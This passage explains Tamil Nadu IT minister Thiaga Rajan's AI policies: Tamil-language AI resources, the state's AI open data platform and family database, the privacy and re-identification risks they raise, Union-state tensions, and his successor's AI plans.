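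In his opening speech he said that AI would improve Tamil and benefit medicine and business. He also said that there was "a fear of what impact these technologies are going to have" on society's political economy, which usually means the way a society distributes wealth and power, according to DT Next's *Tamil will get better with AI, says PTR*. DT Next does not quote any further explanation, but one possible concern is that the owners of AI systems would collect most of the gains, even if AI made every worker more productive. He did not pursue the effect on political economy at the summit in November, where he asked his audience to see AI as an opportunity.

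On the last day he read out a speech in which Stalin claimed that Tamil Nadu was the first Indian state to hold a conference on language technology in the age of AI. DT Next's *TN first to host language tech meet in age of AI* reports that Stalin also credited Thiaga Rajan with helping Tamil keep pace with the world's leading languages in technology. But the conference dealt with the ways Tamil was behind.

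The main difficulty is a shortage of Tamil text. "We are going to operate AI and benefit from it through language," Thiaga Rajan said in The Hindu's *Language will play a key role in AI models* (2024), and he called for a discussion of the huge volume of Tamil data this would require. In Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, more than 40 per cent of pages are in English and less than 0.1 per cent are in Tamil, although about 80 million people speak Tamil.

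The structure of Tamil words makes the shortage worse. Tamil often adds endings to a word where English uses separate words. For example, *vīṭu* is "house", *vīṭṭil* is "in the house" and *vīṭṭiliruntu* is "from the house". A noun can take many forms, so each form appears less often in the training data.

Language models also process text in pieces called tokens. Developers usually build the list of tokens by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the pairs that occur most often in a sample of text. Common English words become single tokens this way, while Tamil words, which are rare in the sample, stay split into several tokens. Tamil text also has more bytes to join, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for each Tamil letter or vowel sign and only one for an English letter. *Vīṭu* takes 12 bytes in Tamil script, and "house" takes five. More tokens make a model slower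 and more expensive to use, and leave less room for the rest of a conversation.

Developers can reduce this problem. When OpenAI introduced its model GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that a new tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, had cut a short Tamil greeting from 116 tokens to 35. The English version went from 27 to 24, so the Tamil greeting now needed about one and a half times as many tokens as the English one, down from more than four times as many. But a better tokeniser does not supply the missing training text.

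Some Tamil tasks remain hard for simpler systems as well. In *Team_Catalysts@DravidianLangTech 2025*, Shanmugavadivel, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained several conventional classifiers, rather than large language models, to sort Tamil tweets about politics by sentiment. Their best one placed eighth among 153 participants with a macro F1 score of 0.2933. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every category equal weight, however few tweets it contains. They did not run the same test in English, so the low score may reflect the difficulty of judging political tweets as much as the language.

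Researchers at Kani Tamil 24 discussed how to build the missing resources. S. Arulmozi, a linguist at the University of Hyderabad, spoke about collections of Tamil text and a Tamil WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The university's *Tamil WordNet and Corpora* describes how the WordNet's makers drew on a modern Tamil thesaurus from 2001 and an existing Hindi WordNet. Such databases take years of expert work, but they can help developers check whether a system has understood a word.

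At the conference, the Tamil Virtual Academy signed an agreement with AI Singapore, a national research programme in a country where Tamil is an official language. AI Singapore had developed SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asian languages. The two agreed to share Tamil data and knowledge, and to use feedback from practical applications to improve the model's Tamil. Darius Liu, AI Singapore's head of strategy, told the conference that Tamil was under-represented in general AI models. The arrangement made sense for a state with language experts and little computing power, although the model belonged to a foreign programme. Thiaga Rajan's department also included four language tools in the AI Mission, and the state's plan for its own Tamil model came from his successor.

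At the November summit he said voice data would be a "game changer" in India, and there are good reasons to agree. About a fifth of Tamil Nadu's residents aged seven or over could not read and write at the 2011 census, and a spoken service could help them without an official or relative typing for them. Everyday spoken Tamil also differs greatly from the formal written language, so a model trained on books and newspapers may handle a farmer's spoken question badly. Developers therefore need recordings of ordinary speech from different districts, and people who can transcribe them.

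Singapore was already working on this. The Singapore website MOHT (2025) reported that the second version of MERaLiON, a speech model from the public research agency A*STAR, could handle Tamil and follow speakers who switch between languages. Older people living alone would soon be able to talk to an assistant based on it. Tamil speakers in Chennai also mix in English, but a model tuned to Singaporean speech would need testing on Tamil Nadu's accents and dialects before a government department there could rely on it.

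## State data, the Union and the end of his term, 2025 to 2026

Thiaga Rajan expected start-ups to do much of the work of bringing AI into government and thought the state could offer them data in return. In May 2025 he told a data-centre convention in Chennai that the government held the most data and could not achieve its plans for public services "without the AI start-ups and innovators", as W.Media's *I’ve seen this industry evolve, I know how important it is* (2025) reported. In October, at the Tamil Nadu Global Startup Summit in Coimbatore, he announced the AI open data platform, which would let start-ups train and test AI models on anonymised state records.

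### The AI open data platform

The platform required a great deal of work inside the government because departments keep their records separately. One may store a date of birth where another stores only an age, or spell the same name differently. Officials had to match each person's records, put them into a common format and correct the errors before the state could remove identifying details and open the data to outsiders. Start-ups "can't get such huge data anywhere else", Thiaga Rajan said in DT Next's *Tamil Nadu to launch AI open data platform for startups, says PTR* (2025). He promised that nobody would be able to identify a person or a household from the data.

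The state was cleaning more than 100 datasets in areas such as agriculture, education and traffic, according to The Federal's *Tamil Nadu IT Minister PTR unveils AI roadmap, outlines 3 core principles*. Thiaga Rajan credited the idea to Uniphore, a speech-AI company that began in Chennai. Companies like Uniphore would be among those to benefit most from data cleaned with public money. The state could reasonably have asked for something in return, such as cheaper tools for its own departments, but the press reports don't mention any such condition.

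He said that the state had linked and checked the data for 370 of its 530 benefit schemes, or about 70 per cent. DT Next reported that this involved 4.4 million people and 80 crore records (800 million), but it probably meant 4.4 crore people (44 million), which is more than half the state's population. The lower figure is almost certainly wrong, because one scheme alone, a monthly payment to women, had 1.14 crore recipients (11.4 million), according to the Government of Tamil Nadu's policy note for 2025-26, and Dinamalar's *TN to deepen AI integration in governance, says Minister Palanivel Thiagarajan* (2025) reported around 4 crore people (40 million).

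The two newspapers also reported different numbers of records, with Dinamalar giving 18 crore. "Eighteen" and "eighty" are easy to confuse in a speech. Dinamalar's other figures fit the larger number better, since 2.3 crore families with an average of 23 schemes each would produce about 53 crore entries.

By October the AI Mission had held workshops for all 55 departments and identified 55 uses for AI, 15 of which had reached the pilot stage. But some of the tools Thiaga Rajan mentioned were older than the mission. A phone app that screens people for cataracts, for example, was in use before he became IT minister. The reports from Coimbatore do not give the app's error rates, so they don't show how often the app misses a cataract, which delays treatment, or sends a healthy person to hospital.

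He also said AI had made crop records more accurate. The state uses these records for crop insurance and estimating farm output. Surveyors recorded the crops on 3.85 crore parcels of land in the winter season of 2024-25, so even a 2 per cent error rate would leave 7.7 lakh wrong entries, too many to recheck on foot. A model can flag doubtful entries by comparing them with photographs or satellite images. This is a relatively safe use of AI, provided an official visits the field before anyone loses an insurance payment.

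### The State Family Database

The State Family Database was the state's main project for linking residents' records. It was under way before Thiaga Rajan became IT minister, as his predecessor Thangaraj said in The Hindu's *Tamil Nadu to launch a ‘State family database’*. By the time of the 2025-26 policy note, TNeGA had combined 38 datasets.

An official enters a person's ration card or Aadhaar number and receives their basic details, a list of their family members, and the benefits they already draw. TNeGA had tested this with several bodies, including the welfare board for informal workers. It had also built a website, the Makkal Portal (*makkal* is Tamil for "people"), where residents would see their own records and the schemes they qualify for. The News Minute's *Makkal ID is not similar to Aadhaar card, says TN e-Governance Director* describes a plan in which every resident would get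 a unique number and the database would provide a "360-degree profile" of each.

Such a profile can help people who do not know what they are entitled to. When a man dies, the state could use the link between the death register and his family's record to offer his widow a pension before she applies. But the link could also stop the pension of a living person whose details resemble those of someone who has died. South First reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, and another organisation objected to a similar plan in Telangana, also a southern state, to send death certificates automatically to the pension database. They feared that it would remove human oversight from welfare decisions. In 2021, Thiaga Rajan had proposed linking the same kinds of records. Tamil Nadu's scholarship system lets students appeal if the computer finds them ineligible, and other schemes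 could do the same.

Srikanth L of Cashless Consumer, a consumer group, was more worried about how much the state would know. He warned in The News Minute that linking electricity connections to Aadhaar could let the government infer who owns property. He also pointed out that the state had sought income tax and provident fund data for the data purity project, which Thiaga Rajan had championed as finance minister. These records could identify wealthy people who claim benefits meant for the poor, but they would also give officials a detailed picture of residents who had claimed nothing.

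People who refused to take part could lose state benefits. Panjiar's *We wrote to the Tamil Nadu government on mandatory submission of Aadhaar* objected to a rule that made Aadhaar compulsory for benefits under all state schemes. The letter asked the government to accept other documents, such as a passport or driving licence, so that people without a working Aadhaar record would not lose their benefits.

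A state official told critics of the new resident number that it was not similar to Aadhaar. That does not address the main objection, which is to the linking of records, and officials could search the database by Aadhaar number anyway. Thiaga Rajan's assurance in Coimbatore applied to the data that start-ups would receive. It could not apply to the family database, because a department has to know who someone is to pay them.

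### Anonymised data and the law

Removing names and Aadhaar numbers is not enough to make data anonymous. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in insurance data that had no names, by matching his date of birth, sex and postcode with the electoral roll.

The same method would work in a Tamil village. Over 80 years there are about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and date of birth, so in a village of 2,000 nearly everyone has a unique one. If the state published ten-year age bands instead, the villagers would fall into 16 groups by age and sex, with about 125 people in each on average. But each further detail, such as occupation or the schemes a person uses, splits these groups again. Households are even harder to hide than individuals, since a couple with three daughters and a grandfather may be the only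 such family in the village. Data on a large group can also reveal private details about its members. If every woman over 70 in the data draws a disability pension, anyone who knows one of them learns that she draws it.

A state app launched in January 2025 lets users look up land ownership documents, so a crop dataset that kept the plot numbers would in effect identify many of the farmers.

The state could reduce these risks by keeping detailed records on its own servers, where start-ups could test their models without taking copies. It could also add small random errors to published statistics so that no single person's record noticeably changes the result, a method called differential privacy. This makes the statistics less accurate, especially for small groups. Family records need far more of this protection than traffic counts, which need little. Reports of his speeches do not describe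 which methods the state would use, so it is hard to judge whether Thiaga Rajan could have kept his promise.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers only data about identifiable people, so properly anonymised records fall outside it. A state may use personal data for welfare without fresh consent, but that permission would not cover giving identifiable records to a company that wants to build a product. A separate exemption allows research and statistics if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person. An earlier bill, from 2019, would have made it a crime to re-identify anonymised data. The Act has no such offence, but a company that re-identified records would again hold personal data and have to follow the Act's ordinary rules.

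Most of those rules were not yet in force. The Union issued the detailed regulations in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply with the main duties, so the deadline fell after his term ended. Biometric Update reported that, even with the Act, privacy advocates considered India's safeguards inadequate for its growing number of digital identity systems.

Residents could meanwhile rely on the constitution. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, and that a government may interfere with it only under a law, for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to that purpose. *State as Data Collector, Child as Data Subject* (Bhatia and Sundaram, 2026) describes how the Madras High Court quashed a Tamil Nadu circular on collecting sensitive data about children. The case concerned the education authorities, not Thiaga Rajan's department, but it shows that a welfare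 purpose is not enough to justify collecting data. The northern state of Haryana had passed a law for its family database in 2021, whereas Tamil Nadu apparently relied on government orders alone, which makes its database easier to challenge in court.

### What he wanted from the Union

In Coimbatore, Thiaga Rajan also said that Tamil Nadu wanted the Union to place an AI centre of excellence in the state. Granting this request for support would not have changed who makes the rules for AI.

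He also complained more generally about the Union's power over the states. A year earlier, he had said that Narendra Modi championed federalism as chief minister of Gujarat but tried to take decisions away from the states as prime minister. In the same conversation, reported in South First's *Restoring balance of federalism, uniform policies on investment* (2024), he urged the Union to work more closely with the states to attract investment. During the 2026 election campaign, he told Outlook that a state governed by the Union's ruling party may receive more money, but "what you gain in resources, you may lose in autonomy". He was not discussing AI, but an AI research centre could also lose autonomy if it depended on Union funds and had to follow the Union's research priorities.

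Thiaga Rajan did not claim in any of these statements that Tamil Nadu should regulate AI companies. Such a claim would have been weak, since a general AI law would most likely fall to Parliament. The state had a better case for a say in national policy, which another minister made.

That minister was T. R. B. Rajaa, who was in charge of industries. IIT Madras' *AI Policy* page attributes a call for continuous policy updates for sovereign AI, meaning AI under a country's or state's own control, only to "Tamil Nadu's Minister", which could be taken to mean the IT minister. But IIT Madras named Rajaa as chief guest at its conclave on safe and trusted AI, which opened on 10 December 2025, and the remarks match his speech there. According to DT Next's *TN’s goal is to democratise AI access, says TRB Rajaa*, he said that AI must "empower and not exclude" and that regulation should be flexible and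 centred on people. He also wanted the Union to consult every state, because a policy that suited Tamil Nadu might not suit Assam or Gujarat.

The Union had published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* a month before. They set out seven principles, including fairness, accountability and "innovation over restraint", and recommended relying on existing laws for now instead of passing a new AI law. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, an AI researcher at IIT Madras, had drafted them. Rajaa's call for flexible rules was compatible with this approach, but his demand for consultation pointed to a gap, because the guidelines proposed a coordinating group drawn mainly from Union ministries and regulators. By contrast, Tamil Nadu had a vote in the GST Council, though Thiaga Rajan had attacked the council's voting rules.

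The Union kept to its approach as public concern about AI grew. In September 2026 its IT ministry announced that India did not need to slow down its work on AI, according to an editorial in the Tamil newspaper Dinamani.

The word "sovereign" also left open which government would be in control. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, senior Union officials described sovereign AI as national control over how systems are designed, deployed and governed. One of them, Abhishek Singh, added that it did not mean working in isolation, according to IANS's *Sovereign AI holds control, solutions for India’s real challenges, says policymakers* (2026). The deep-tech policy from Thiaga Rajan's term had a similar national aim, to strengthen "India's technological sovereignty", according to iTNT Hub's *DeepTech Startup Policy* (2026). The research institute IMPRI noted that Tamil Nadu also had an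 agreement with Sarvam, an Indian company that trains its models on Indian languages. Working with an Indian company makes a state less dependent on foreign suppliers, but the state controls the resulting models only if its contract gives it the right to inspect, change and keep them.

### The 2026 election and his successor

In April 2026 Thiaga Rajan told Outlook that most polls pointed to another DMK government and that he would be happy with at least 55 per cent of the vote in Madurai Central. He lost the seat, and the DMK lost power to the Tamilaga Vettri Kazhagam (TVK), a new party led by the film actor C. Joseph Vijay, who became chief minister.

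On 21 May R. Kumar, a civil engineer who had founded a concrete products company, took over the department, whose name now began with "artificial intelligence". Tamil Nadu was the second state to appoint an AI minister, after Kerala, according to The Week's *After Kerala, Tamil Nadu also gets minister of AI* (2026). TVK had promised AI hubs in four cities to support 1,000 deep-tech start-ups. The new title did not give the state more power to regulate AI.

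Eight days later, Shivakumar (2026) reported in *Tamil Nadu steps up AI ambitions with Tamil-language model plans* that the state was exploring large language models for Tamil and investing more in graphics processors. The source was Pradeep Yadav, the department's most senior civil servant. Since Kumar had only just arrived, officials may have begun some of this work under Thiaga Rajan.

In the department's policy note that August, Kumar returned to the 2020 ethics policy, which Thiaga Rajan had left unused. Under his plans, officials would assess AI systems with TAM-DEF, the policy's list of problems, and DEEP-MAX, its scorecard. According to Deccan Chronicle's *TN Pushes AI, Digital Governance And High-Speed Connectivity* (2026), residents affected by a decision made with AI would also have the right to know that AI was involved, receive a written explanation in Tamil or English, and ask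 a designated officer to review the decision.

These rights fill a large gap, because the 2020 policy gave residents no way to complain. How much they help will depend on what the state counts as AI. A simple program that compares two lists can wrongly cancel a pension, and if the state does not regard that program as AI, the pensioner may get neither an explanation nor a review. A policy note also lacks the force of law, so residents might find the rights hard to enforce in court.

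DT Next reported that the note also proposed dividing the state's AI work between two companies. Tamil Nadu AI Vision, a commercial company, would sell computing services, take on AI projects and buy stakes in the companies that run them. State agencies would still own the land and could give the company long leases. The AI Mission, until then a programme within TNeGA, would become a not-for-profit company responsible for AI governance, the Tamil language model, Tamil datasets, training and research partnerships. It would also take on quantum technology, animation and gaming.

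Separating the two helps because the people responsible for governance would not have to earn a profit from AI. But the AI Mission would still build the Tamil model, support start-ups and oversee the use of AI, so it could end up assessing its own products. TNeGA had a similar conflict of roles under the 2020 policy. An outside body that tested the systems and published the results would reduce this conflict. The state would also own shares in AI projects through the commercial company, which could make ministers reluctant to impose costly conditions on those projects.

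Other plans were at an early stage. The August budget gave Rs 5 crore for a feasibility study of Arivagam, a proposed AI city with a university and a laboratory for testing semiconductor hardware, according to IANS's *Revised Budget for 2026-27* (2026). ELCOT, the state's electronics company, was to set up an AI centre of excellence like the one Thiaga Rajan had sought from the Union. Daily Thanthi reported that ELCOT signed an agreement in November 2026 with IITM Pravartak, a technology foundation at IIT Madras, for an AI data centre to serve the state government. The AI Mission's original budget two years earlier had provided for two GPU servers.
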